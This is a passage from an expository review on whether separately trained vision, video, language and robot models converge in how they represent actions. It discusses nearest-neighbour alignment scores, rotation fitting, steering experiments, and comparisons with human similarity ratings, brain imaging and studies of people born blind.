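The models share 7 of 10 neighbours, so the score is 0.7. Two unrelated models would score $k/(n-1)$ on average, which is 0.5 here. Rescaling the score so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1 gives $(0.7-0.5)/(1-0.5)=0.4$. Studies typically use about 1,000 items and $k=10$, so their chance score is only about 0.01.

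The score does not depend on the order of the first $k$ neighbours or on any neighbours beyond them. It also doesn't show why two clips are neighbours. Clips of slicing bread and buttering bread may be close in both models just because both involve bread.

### Fitting a rotation

A second method tests whether one model's embeddings can be rotated to match another's. Researchers use the same calculation to translate words without a dictionary. Suppose model A represents "slice" as (1, 0) and "pour" as (0, 1), while model B represents them as (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Rotating A's embeddings a quarter turn anticlockwise gives exactly B's. We then check whether the same rotation works for a word that wasn't used to find it. If "stir" is (0.6, 0.8) in A, the rotation takes it to (−0.8, 0.6), which we can compare with B's embedding of "stir".

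If B's embedding is instead (0.8, 0.6), no rotation will fit all three words. The cosine similarity of "stir" and "pour" is 0.8 in A and −0.8 in B, and a rotation can't change similarities within a model.

With many words and dimensions, the researcher puts the centred embeddings of the two models into tables $X$ and $Y$, with one row per word, and calculates

$$Y^\top X=U\Sigma V^\top,\qquad R=UV^\top$$

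The matrices $V$ and $U$ pick out corresponding directions in the two models, and $\Sigma$ records how strongly they go together. Leaving out $\Sigma$ gives a map that turns the embeddings without stretching them. (It may also reflect them, as in a mirror.)

A map that can stretch is a weaker test because, from a space of 768 dimensions, it can usually match up to 768 pairs of words exactly, even if the pairs are random. It is therefore important to test the map on words that the researcher held back when fitting it.

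### Disputes about what converges

Gröger and colleagues tested the hypothesis by applying their correction for model size to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. One measure, centred kernel alignment, compares the full tables of similarities. The correlation between its scores and the capability of the language model fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. For a second measure, mutual nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are near each other but not on the distances between them. A check with video encoders gave a similar result, although the trend for neighbours appeared only with the larger encoders.

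According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026), that comparison changed two things at once. Nearest-neighbour measures are local and ignore exact distances, whereas centred kernel alignment is global and depends on them. To separate the two, the paper introduces a global measure that also ignores exact distances. It finds the shortest network of links that connects all the items in each model, then counts the links the two networks share. This measure also rose with capability, so the paper argues that global structure converges too.

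The argument is weaker than it seems, because the shortest network always includes the link between each item and its nearest neighbour. The two measures therefore overlap by construction, and their rank correlation across the 204 pairs was 0.968.

The team's second finding is more informative. They gave each shared link a weight that falls as its lengths $d_X$ and $d_Y$ in the two models differ, after putting the models on a common scale:

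$$w=\exp\!\left(-\frac{|\ln d_X-\ln d_Y|}{\tau}\right)$$

A smaller $\tau$ makes the test stricter. If the two distances differ by 10 per cent, the weight is 0.91 when $\tau$ is 1 and 0.39 when it is 0.1. Averaged over all the model pairs, the neighbour score kept 86 per cent of its value when $\tau$ was 1, 39 per cent when it was 0.1 and 6 per cent when it was 0.01. We would expect about these figures if the distances typically differed by 15 to 20 per cent. As the test became stricter, the score also rose less steeply with capability. The result was much the same for 143 pairs of video and text models.

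*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains such disagreements by ordering the criteria for agreement from weak to strong. The original hypothesis is that models agree in the strongest sense, but the evidence for it comes from neighbour overlap, one of the weakest criteria. For example, two models can both place slicing and stirring among the ten actions closest to chopping but disagree about which of the two is closer.

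#### When agreement is guaranteed

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves that under ideal conditions two separately trained models learn the same embeddings up to a rotation. The theorem covers models trained to give similar embeddings to both members of a pair. One model might learn from pairs of photographs of the same scene and the other from pairs of captions of the same scene. Neither learns from the other's data, but the pairs link the same states of the world.

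A language model learns by predicting the next word in a passage, and a passage and its continuation share a writer and a style as well as a subject. Balestriero and LeCun argue that this is why language models align only partly with vision models, and mostly through scale. They trained a 109-million-parameter text encoder on texts that accompany the same web images. Its neighbour score with the image encoder DINOv2 was 0.184, compared with 0.154 for a 72-billion-parameter language model.

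The proof assumes that each observation is enough to determine the state of the world. The photograph of the half-open door violates this assumption because it doesn't show whether the door is opening or closing. The film of the fox and the rabbit may satisfy it, but even if the theorem holds there, it doesn't establish whether a model would group the film under chasing or fleeing.

### What counts as a high score

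Huh and colleagues reported an alignment score of about 0.16 between vision and language models and left open whether that was high or low. Comparing it with shuffled pairings shows only that it is above chance. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) adds two comparisons that are more useful, one with models of the same kind of data and one with models trained jointly on pictures and text.

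On two collections with good captions, separately trained vision and language models had agreement scores above 0.3. This was higher than CLIP's score for its own pictures and captions, even though CLIP was explicitly trained to match them. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models scored about 0.5, so 0.3 is substantial for a comparison across kinds of data, but agreement could clearly be higher.

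Researchers also disagree about whether better language models still align better with vision models. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that the trend did not extend to newer families of language models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* attributes this to the captions. Among 21 language models, the correlation between scores on a test of general knowledge and alignment with a vision model was 0.46 on short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 on detailed captions written by people. Shortening the detailed captions to a tenth of their length lowered the correlation only to 0.59, so caption quality seems to matter more than length. If so, captions that describe actions badly should lower the measured agreement about actions, whatever the models have learned.

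### More frames and more captions

*Dynamic Reflections* (Zhu, Han and colleagues, 2025) was the first large comparison to use video, and it covered 121 vision and language models. The main test used 1,024 YouTube clips of about ten seconds, each captioned by ten people. When a strong image model received one frame per clip and the language model received one caption, the score was about 0.21. With more frames and all ten captions, the best scores approached 0.4.

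They summarised the gains with a formula for $f$ frames and $c$ captions:

$$\text{score}=S-\left(C_f f^{-\alpha}+C_c c^{-\beta}\right)$$

Here $S$ is the score that unlimited data would approach, and the two terms in the bracket are the losses from having too few frames and too few captions. Using the published constants, the formula gives these values for VideoMAEv2, a video encoder that learned without text, and for DINOv2, whose embeddings the researchers averaged over frames:

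| | 1 frame, 1 caption | 16 frames, 1 caption | 16 frames, 10 captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAEv2 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| DINOv2 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

No one retrained the models, so thin test data partly explains the low scores in earlier studies. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that words and pictures agreed much better when several examples were averaged.

The video encoder gains more from extra frames than the image encoder does, possibly because information about movement helps it agree with the captions. Part of the gain may also arise because a single frame is an unnatural input for a model trained on moving clips, which lowers its one-frame score. With 16 frames and ten captions, its advantage over averaged still images is only 0.02. Averaging discards the order of the frames, so most of the agreement on these clips evidently doesn't depend on order.

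Among video encoders trained without text, those that aligned better with language also tended to classify actions better in Kinetics and Something-Something V2. They were also better at estimating depth and camera position. Alignment may therefore reflect an encoder's general quality more than how well it represents actions.

#### How far topics alone could go

A clip and its caption can have the same neighbours because of the objects and the scene. Suppose the 1,024 clips fell into 32 topics of 32 clips each, such as cooking, football and hairdressing. If a video encoder and a language model recognised the topic perfectly but had no other information, each would pick its ten neighbours at random from the 31 other clips on the same topic. On average, they would share 10/31 of their neighbours, for a score of 0.32. With 16 topics of 64 clips, they would score 0.16, the figure that Huh and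 colleagues found hard to interpret.

Real clips don't divide so neatly, and real models certainly represent more than topics, but the calculation shows that models can reach scores in the published range without agreeing at all about what people are doing. A pan and a stove in a clip, or the words "pan" and "stove" in a caption, are enough to place the clip among the cooking clips. The usual correction for chance shuffles clips across all topics, so it counts agreement about topics as real agreement.

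#### Before and after

Zhu, Han and colleagues also tested whether the agreement depends on the order of events. One test used 180 simple animations in which a shape of one colour appears before or after a shape of another. For two colours there are four possible captions:

| Caption | What appears first |
|---|---|
| A red circle appears before a blue circle | red |
| A blue circle appears after a red circle | red |
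| A blue circle appears before a red circle | blue |
| A red circle appears after a blue circle | blue |

The first two captions mean the same thing, but the language models tended to place the first closest to the third, which has the same words in a different order and the opposite meaning. The other two captions were about equally close to the first, although only the second shares its meaning. In this test the text embeddings behaved much like unordered bags of words. The embeddings came from fairly early layers, so later layers may represent order better.

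With three neighbours ($k=3$), many pairs of models scored close to 1 even though they disagreed about order, because each animation has three others with the same colours and a model can find all three from the colours alone. The disagreement showed up only with one or two neighbours.

The second test used 512 real videos. Zhu, Han and colleagues replaced each caption with one that described the same events in a different order, then found its neighbours among the original captions of other videos. Agreement with the video encoders fell only a little, though more for the encoders that had aligned best. This test would probably show a small drop even for a model that represented order perfectly. If someone chops the onions after frying the meat instead of before, the closest other videos are still cooking videos. A stricter test would include other videos of the same events in both orders,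 as the animations do.

### Steering one video model with another

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) compare how changes inside models affect their outputs, instead of comparing how the models represent each clip. For every action a video classifier can name, they calculated the direction in one of its inner layers that most increases that action's score. Moving a clip's representation in the "folding" direction pushes the model towards answering "folding", whatever the clip shows.

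They then used some of the actions to fit a rotation from the first classifier's directions to the second's. For each remaining action, they rotated the first classifier's direction, added it while the second classifier processed a clip, and recorded whether the second classifier's top answer changed to that action.

| | Kinetics | Something-Something V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Video models | 8, from 6 families | 3 |
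| Actions for fitting the rotation | 318 | 139 |
| Actions held back for the test | 80 | 35 |
| Success by guessing | 0.25% | 0.57% |

The average success rate for each group of model pairs was between 48 and 68 per cent, compared with at most 0.2 per cent for a rotation fitted to shuffled pairs of actions. Individual pairs of models varied widely. On Kinetics, directions from a convolutional network (an older design than the transformers in the other families) worked 57 to 98 per cent of the time in four of the five transformer families. The fifth, VideoMAE, was hard to steer with directions from any source, with success rates between 12 and 37 per cent.

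The Kinetics result could reflect objects and scenes rather than actions. A "playing guitar" direction, for example, may largely represent the presence of a guitar. Shuffling the frames hardly changed the models' accuracy on Kinetics or the directions.

Results on Something-Something V2, whose labels don't name objects, are better evidence. Shuffling the frames sharply reduced every model's accuracy on this dataset. The rotation still worked for mapping the held-back actions between models in both directions, and VideoMAE and another transformer, TimeSformer, agreed more closely than they had on Kinetics. V-JEPA 2, whose encoder was trained without labels, agreed with these two about as closely as they agreed with each other. This part of the study is small, since three models give only six ordered pairs to test.

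#### What the labels contribute

All the classifiers in each comparison had learned the same human-made list of actions from clips that people had labeled. Both models had already learned to name the 80 or 35 test actions, which were left out only when fitting the rotation. The experiment therefore can't show that two video models would divide up actions in the same way without human labels.

The labels don't fully explain the agreement, though, because a classifier receives each label as a number that contains no information about which actions are alike. If "folding something" is number 12 and "unfolding something" is number 140, the model has to learn from the clips that the two are related. The rotation succeeds only if both models have learned similar relations. Most of the agreement about these relations must therefore come from the videos, although people supplied the categories.

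Another result suggests that labels still matter a good deal. In the late layers of the Kinetics models, different families agreed more about the directions that lead to labels than about the representations of the clips. Murphy and Brostow found a similar limit with still images. When an image encoder was trained without labels and only a simple classifier on top of it was trained with them, its directions agreed with those of language models less than an untrained baseline did. V-JEPA 2 may have done better because its classifier has four attention layers trained on labelled actions. Its encoder also contributed, since replacing it with an untrained one sharply reduced the agreement.

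Murphy and Brostow also compared the eight Kinetics models with five language models, using 40 actions whose names the two kinds of model shared. All 40 video-language pairs agreed more than expected by chance. This is some of the most direct evidence that video and language models relate actions in similar ways. For objects, they also used directions from language models to steer image classifiers. These directions had about a fifth of the effect of the classifiers' own. They did not report the same experiment for actions, so the results don't show whether object or action concepts transfer better.

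### Models that act

Another comparison uses robot policies, which learn about actions by performing them. *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations* (Milano and Nolfi, 2026) trained a policy in BabyAI, a simulated grid world, to carry out instructions such as "pick up the blue key". The policy learned what the words meant only by imitating a program that performed the tasks. Its 108 instructions combine six verb phrases, three objects and six colours.

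Milano and Nolfi compared the policy's embeddings of these instructions with those of language models trained on ordinary text. About 70 per cent of an instruction's 15 nearest neighbours in the policy's embeddings were also among its 15 nearest in Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, compared with about 14 per cent expected by chance. The overlap with BERT was 35 per cent. They take the results as evidence that language and action converge on a shared organisation of meaning.

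The scores for smaller numbers of neighbours suggest a more modest reading:

| Neighbours compared | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by the policy and Llama | 4% | 25% | 47% | 70% |

The overlap rises almost in proportion to the number of neighbours, as it would if each model's neighbours were drawn at random from the same pool of about 21 instructions. The models seem to agree on a broad group of instructions but hardly at all on which one within it is closest.

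The group may not be based on the action. Each instruction shares its verb phrase with 17 others and its colour with 17 others, so grouping by either would produce similar scores. Milano and Nolfi could distinguish the two by listing the shared neighbours. They could also test the policy before training, because an untrained network may already give similar embeddings to sentences with words in common.

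#### Watching and doing

Mirror neurons are brain cells that become active both when an animal performs an action and when it watches another perform it. In *Embodied Representation Alignment with Mirror Neurons*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked whether two separately trained models would have something similar. They compared ViCLIP, a model that matches videos to text, with ARP, a policy that controls a simulated robot arm.

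One study kept two models fixed and trained a linear map from each into a shared space, so that watching and performing the same task produced similar embeddings. On new examples, the maps matched the two more than 60 per cent of the time. Agreement rose quickly as the models themselves were trained, and was higher for tasks the models got right.

This method measures what information simple maps can extract from both models. It doesn't show that the models already represent the same actions as similar, because the maps can use a small part of each embedding and ignore the rest. The experiment also gives the two models much in common besides the action. A video and a performance count as a match if they have the same instruction, such as "take the steak off the grill". ARP receives that instruction as an input, and ViCLIP has learned to match videos to sentences. The tasks involve different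 objects, so maps that extract only whether a grill is present could find the right match without any information about removing a steak.

### A fair comparison of objects and actions

None of these studies shows whether models agree less about actions than about objects. Zhou and colleagues come closest, because they measured both with the same two models. But they did not match their nouns and verbs for frequency or concreteness, and their pictures of actions also showed the participants. Zhu, Han and colleagues scored whole clips, so their scores combined agreement about the objects with agreement about the action. Murphy and Brostow used different models for objects and for actions. The two studies of robot policies did not measure agreement about objects separately.

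*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) found that common words align better between language models and text encoders. It suggests that the random error in a word's embedding shrinks with the square root of its frequency, so a word that is four times as common would have half the error. If the nouns in a study are more common than the verbs, models will agree more about the nouns even if objects and actions are equally easy to represent. Comparisons of nouns and verbs should therefore control for frequency. They should also control for concreteness, since images give an encoder little information about words like "think" or "justice".

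To control for objects, researchers could film every action with every object. For example, people can fold, tear, crumple and throw paper, cloth, foil and a large leaf, which makes 16 combinations. To measure agreement about actions, they would look for the neighbours of "tearing paper" only among clips without paper. To measure agreement about objects, they would search only clips without tearing. The two scores would come from the same clips, the same models and the same number of candidates. The captions would need varied wording, or the language model could find the matching clips just by detecting repeated words, which may have happened with the BabyAI instructions.

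The correction for chance would also have to account for the groups. Gröger and colleagues note that their method needs restricted shuffles when items come in clusters. In the example with 32 topics, shuffling only within each topic would raise the baseline from 0.01 to 0.32, so only agreement beyond what the topics explain would count.

*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) compares changes that alter the meaning of a picture or caption, such as removing an object or shuffling who does what, with changes that alter only the appearance. A researcher could add the same control to a video study. They could reverse a clip of someone folding paper and check whether its neighbours shift from folding to unfolding, then change the colour of the paper and check that the neighbours stay the same.

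The models should include a video encoder and a language model trained without labels or captions linking the two, because otherwise their agreement may come from the people who wrote those labels or captions. Comparing the averages of two separate sets of examples would show whether noise could explain any remaining gap, as with the pictures that Zhou and colleagues used.

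## Do models and people agree about actions?

Two separately trained models can agree about which actions are alike and still differ from people. Researchers compare models with people using people's ratings of how similar two words, sentences or films are. For sentences with reversed roles, people and language models disagreed sharply. For single verbs, agreement depends a good deal on the kind of action.

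### Similarity and association

Coffee and cups are associated but not very similar, since one is a drink and the other is crockery. WordSim-353, once the most popular set of ratings for testing models, gives the pair 6.8 out of 10 because its instructions did not separate similarity from association. For *SimLex-999*, Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014) paid 500 native English speakers to rate similarity alone. Their 999 pairs include nouns, verbs and adjectives, some concrete and some abstract. A later collection, SimVerb-3500, provides similarity ratings for 3,500 pairs of verbs.

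Association is a particular problem with actions, because people carry them out in routines. Slicing bread and buttering it happen in the same kitchen within a minute of each other, but the movements and results differ. Hill and colleagues found that models captured association better than similarity, and agreed with people much less than people agreed with each other. Those models date from 2014 or earlier, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

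The standard for human agreement can also be too low. On WordSim-353, one model's similarities had a correlation of 0.713 with the average rating, while two people's ratings had a correlation of only 0.611 with each other. The model seems to do better than people, but the average is less noisy than any one person's ratings. Suppose each person's ratings have a correlation of $a$ with the average of a very large group, and people depart from that average independently. The correlation between two people is then $a^2$, so

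$$a=\sqrt{0.611}\approx 0.78$$

and a typical person would agree with the average better than the model did.

### Peeking, hobbling and pinching

*There’s more to “sparkle” than meets the eye* (Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues, 2019) reports ratings of 2,041 pairs of verbs by 22 sighted people and 25 people blind from birth. *Identifying and Interpreting Non-Aligned Human Conceptual Representations Using Language Modeling* (Bao and Hasson, 2024) compares these ratings with GloVe, an older set of word embeddings learned from 6 billion words. The table gives the rank correlations for the sighted group.

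| Kind of verb | Examples | Correlation with GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Sight | peek, stare | 0.69 |
| Giving off light | glow, flash | 0.49 |
| Finding out | notice, learn | 0.48 |
| Manner of motion | roll, hobble | 0.35 |
| Sounds people and animals make | whisper, bark | 0.32 |
| Sounds objects make | beep, clang | 0.16 |
| Touch | stroke, pinch | 0.14 |

Bedny and colleagues also had a separate group of sighted people rate the verbs. The two sighted groups' ratings correlated at 0.84 for verbs of sight, 0.91 for light and 0.75 for motion. GloVe's correlation was fairly close to this human agreement for sight but less than half of it for motion.

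The score for touch is surprisingly low, since these verbs describe ordinary things that people do with their hands. Disagreement among the raters doesn't explain it, because a typical sighted person's ratings of these verbs had a correlation of about 0.5 with the rest of the group's. A more likely cause is that GloVe mixes a word's different meanings, so "stroke" includes the medical emergency, "pet" the animal and "tap" the faucet. A language model that takes the surrounding sentence into account might do much better.

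GloVe also contains more information about touch than its overall similarities suggest. For each kind of verb, Bao and Hasson selected the subset of GloVe's 300 numbers that best reproduced people's ratings. They then tested the selection on pairs involving a verb they had left out. The correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.38 for touch and from 0.33 to 0.40 for motion.

### Films of everyday actions

Similarity judgements of videos avoid the problem of words with several meanings. *A data-driven investigation of human action representations* (2023) used such judgements for two large sets of videos of everyday actions. The researchers found that nine or ten properties, which each video has to some degree, were enough to reproduce the judgements. When other participants named these properties, most related to food, work, home life, other people and emotions, and one related to the visual setting.

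These are mostly properties of the situation, and none is a way of moving. People judging intuitively may group frying an egg with laying the table because both are part of a meal, although the movements have little in common.

A video encoder could agree with people to some extent just by recognising the setting, as two models could agree with each other. The same encoder would deserve a poor score on SimVerb-3500, where raters had to disregard association. Agreement with people about films is therefore weak evidence that a model represents the action, unless the films share a setting or people are told to ignore it.

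Scores for how well models agree with people about films of actions aren't directly comparable with scores for photographs of single objects. With a film of someone frying an egg, people can base their judgement on the pan, the stove, the person or the frying, while a photograph of a cup gives them fewer options.

### Do people agree more about objects?

If people agreed with each other less about actions than about objects, even good models would agree with them less about actions. In *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, Hauptman, Elli and colleagues (2025) had people judge pairs of nouns and pairs of verbs on the same four-point scale. The nouns named birds, mammals, and natural and man-made places. The verbs described light, sounds, and actions of the hand and mouth. Both words in a pair came from the same category, such as two birds or two hand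 actions.

Sighted people agreed with each other at least as well about verbs as about nouns. Each person's ratings had an average correlation with the rest of the group's of 0.50 for verbs and 0.42 for nouns. The difference is small compared with the variation between individuals, and the choice of pairs probably made the nouns hard. For example, few people who live in a city can say how a crow differs from a dove except in looks and sound. Gentner's hypothesis is about distinctions like that between a dog and a cup, which are broader than any this experiment required.

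Still, the result means that if a model agrees with people less about verbs than about nouns, researchers can't assume the cause is noisier human judgements of verbs.

### Events and objects in the brain

People could agree equally well about events and objects and still represent them differently. In *A Common Representational Code for Event and Object Concepts in the Brain* (2025), Tong, Binder and colleagues scanned people as they rated how familiar they were with the meanings of 320 nouns, half for objects and half for events. According to an earlier conference report on this work, *A Shared Representational Code for Object and Event Concepts* by Tong, Fernandino and colleagues, 39 participants saw each word six times over three sessions. The objects were animals, foods, tools and vehicles, and the events included social events and sounds.

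The first analysis used representational similarity analysis to compare people's judgements with the activity in each brain area. Judgements and activity were correlated for both events and objects in every area examined, including areas that earlier researchers had assigned to only events or only objects.

The second analysis tested for a shared code. It described each word by ratings on 65 features of experience, such as how strongly people associate the word with particular senses and emotions. If $f_k(w)$ is the rating of word $w$ on feature $k$, the predicted activity at one place in the brain is

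$$\text{activity}(w)=\beta_1f_1(w)+\beta_2f_2(w)+\dots+\beta_{65}f_{65}(w)$$

where each weight $\beta_k$ expresses how strongly that place responds to the feature.

Take an invented example with two features, sound and touch. Suppose "drum" is rated 5 for sound and 2 for touch and produces an activity of 11, while "spoon" is rated 1 and 4 and produces an activity of 4. The weights must then be 2 for sound and 0.5 for touch. If "storm" is rated 5 and 1, its predicted activity is 10.5. An accurate prediction would mean that weights learned from objects also work for an event.

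Tong and colleagues found that models and people do agree about actions. A model fitted to brain activity for objects could identify events from brain activity, and a model fitted to events could identify objects. *Shared neural representation of events and objects*, a summary by Fernandino, one of the researchers, reports that the method also worked from tools to animals. The model's features also accounted for why some brain areas respond more to events and others to objects. For example, an area that responds to sound would be more active for events if events tend to be noisier, even without a separate code for events.

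This is good evidence for shared features, but the prediction only has to be better than chance, so some of the code could still be specific to events. The choice of words may also have favoured sharing, because they were all nouns. Someone who thinks about a wedding probably pictures objects and people, such as a cake, a dress and guests. A verb like "slice" or "chase" might bring fewer particular things to mind.

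#### Separate networks for nouns and verbs

Other results seem to suggest the opposite. In *A Double Dissociation in Sensitivity to Verb and Noun Semantics* (2019), Elli and colleagues played people the same eight kinds of noun and verb that Hauptman and colleagues later used. They trained classifiers to identify the kind of word from activity in each brain area. The classifiers distinguished the kinds of verb more accurately than the kinds of noun in the left middle temporal gyrus, a strip along the side of the brain, but did better with nouns in three other areas.

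The two findings are compatible because the classifiers also beat chance with the less favoured kind of word in every area. Elli and colleagues showed that some areas carry more information about verbs, while Tong and colleagues showed that areas with such preferences can still use the same features for events and objects. For example, the area that responds to sound could distinguish "boom" from "whisper" much better than "barn" from "garage", because only the first pair refers to things that differ much in sound. A classifier would then do better with verbs there, even though the same weights apply to every word.

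The studies also differ in word class. Elli and colleagues compared verbs with nouns for animals and places, so their words differed in both grammar and the kind of thing they referred to. Tong and colleagues kept the grammar constant. Some of the separation that Elli and colleagues found could therefore come from the grammar of verbs rather than from events.

The separation is also less secure than it first appeared. When Hauptman and colleagues repeated the experiment, the classifiers did better with verbs than with nouns in the middle temporal area of the blind group, but not of the sighted group. *Nouns, verbs, objects, actions, and abstractions* found no effect of word class in this part of the brain when the researchers controlled the meanings more closely. *Noun and verb processing in aphasia* studied people who had lost some language after brain damage, using nouns and verbs matched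 on several aspects of meaning. Damage to wide areas of the left temporal and parietal lobes affected both word classes, while damage to some frontal areas affected only verbs, so a partial difference remains.

### What a body adds

If concepts consist partly of sensory and motor features, a model without a body should have trouble with those features. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, gave four language models the instructions that people had followed to rate about 4,400 words. Seven ratings were general, such as how pleasant or concrete a word's meaning is. Six were about the senses, and five were about movement, such as how much people experience "flower" through actions of the hand or torso.

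The researchers compared each model with individual people, and those people with one another. The table shows the number of features on which there was no evidence that the model agreed with people less than they agreed with one another.

| | General (7) | Senses (6) | Movement (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

This is a lenient standard. A model that always gave the average human rating would agree with individual people more than they agree with each other, for the same reason that a typical person scores above 0.611 on WordSim-353. It is therefore serious that three of the models fail the standard on all 11 bodily features.

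GPT-4 agreed with individual people about the hand and arm better than they agreed with one another. For the foot, mouth and torso, it fell short of human agreement by only 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, whereas the other models usually fell short by more than one. GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text, and it improved on GPT-3.5 most for features closely related to vision. But the two models differ in many other ways, so images may not fully explain the improvement.

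Xu and colleagues conclude that models do worst on movement, but whether this holds depends on the model and the measure. They also compared how each model and each person arranged the words when all the features of one kind were considered together. By this measure, the two OpenAI models were clearly worse on movement than on the senses, while the two Google models were equally poor on both.

#### Learning about the body from ratings

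Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, tested whether a model could improve without a body. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings and compared its arrangement of 1,572 English words with people's arrangement.

| Further training | All bodily features | Movement only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.192 | 0.105 |
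| Dutch ratings of the senses | 0.577 | 0.345 |
| English ratings of the senses and movement | 0.724 | not given |

The middle row is the most informative because the Dutch ratings contained nothing about movement, yet the model's correlation with people on movement more than tripled, to a still modest 0.345. The model must already have learned something from text about how people use their bodies that its original ratings did not reflect. Movement is also related to the senses. People handle what they can touch, so the model could have inferred a rating for the hand from what it had learned about touch.

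None of these ratings directly tests agreement about actions. They cover all kinds of words, including "flower" and "justice", and measure how much a part of the body is involved. A model could rate the torso's involvement in "throw" too low and still place the word next to "toss".

### Knowing about light without seeing it

Studies of people blind from birth offer another way to test how much experience someone needs to understand an action concept. The psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied Kelly, a blind four-year-old girl who held out her hands when someone told her to look. When asked to make sure her mother couldn't see an object, she put it in her pocket. She evidently understood that "look" meant something different for her than for her mother.

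Bedny and colleagues tested much finer distinctions. They compared the average ratings of the blind group, and of the sighted one, with those of the separate sighted group:

| | Blind group | Sighted group |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs of sight | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Verbs of light | 0.93 | 0.91 |

The blind participants separated verbs for quick looks, such as "glance", from verbs for long ones, such as "stare". They arranged verbs of light by brightness, which separated "blaze" from "glow", and by steadiness, which separated "blaze" from "flash". They agreed with one another about these verbs as much as sighted people did.

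One objection is that blind people may know only which words occur together. Bedny and colleagues reply that blind people also define verbs of light sensibly and use them appropriately in conversation. The comparison with GloVe, which was trained on 6 billion words, supports this reply. GloVe's correlation with the blind group's ratings of these verbs was 0.64, well below the 0.93 between blind and sighted people. If the blind participants learned these meanings from language, they learned more from it than GloVe did.

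Hauptman and colleagues found that blind and sighted people agreed less about animals than about verbs of light. The two groups' average ratings had a correlation of 0.85 for verbs of light and 0.88 for the other verbs, but only 0.70 for animals and 0.60 for birds. Hauptman and colleagues suggest that verbs of light are easy to learn from conversation because they differ in only a few respects. Birds differ in shape, colour and size in ways that seem arbitrary, and people seldom describe them in full. How much a concept depends on experience may therefore have less to do with whether it is an action than with how fully people describe it.

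Bao and Hasson argue that blindness changes the meanings of some verbs, though not mainly verbs about vision. In their analysis, different parts of GloVe best predicted blind and sighted people's ratings of motion verbs, and the parts for blind people had more to do with social life and thinking. The evidence for motion verbs is weak. On verbs that weren't used to select the parts, those selected for blind people predicted their ratings slightly worse than all of GloVe did (0.29 against 0.35). Bedny and colleagues also found no difference in how well blind and sighted individuals agreed with the separate group about motion verbs.

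The brain scans also show little effect of blindness on event concepts. *Typical Neural Representations of Action Verbs Develop without Vision* (Bedny, Caramazza and colleagues, 2012) showed that the middle temporal area responds to action verbs even in people born blind. Researchers once thought it responded to these verbs because it stores visual memories of movement, which people born blind don't have. Blind people might rely on the sound of bouncing instead of the sight of it. But light makes no sound, and Hauptman and colleagues found that the area responded more to verbs describing light than to nouns in both blind and sighted people.

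These findings show that people can learn many action concepts without vision, but not whether they could learn them without a body. People born blind slice bread, throw balls and climb stairs, so they have experience of movement that no language model has. They lack direct experience, as a model does, only for verbs of light and sight, such as "twinkle", which nobody can learn by touch. For "throw" or "pinch", people born without arms would be a closer comparison to a language model.
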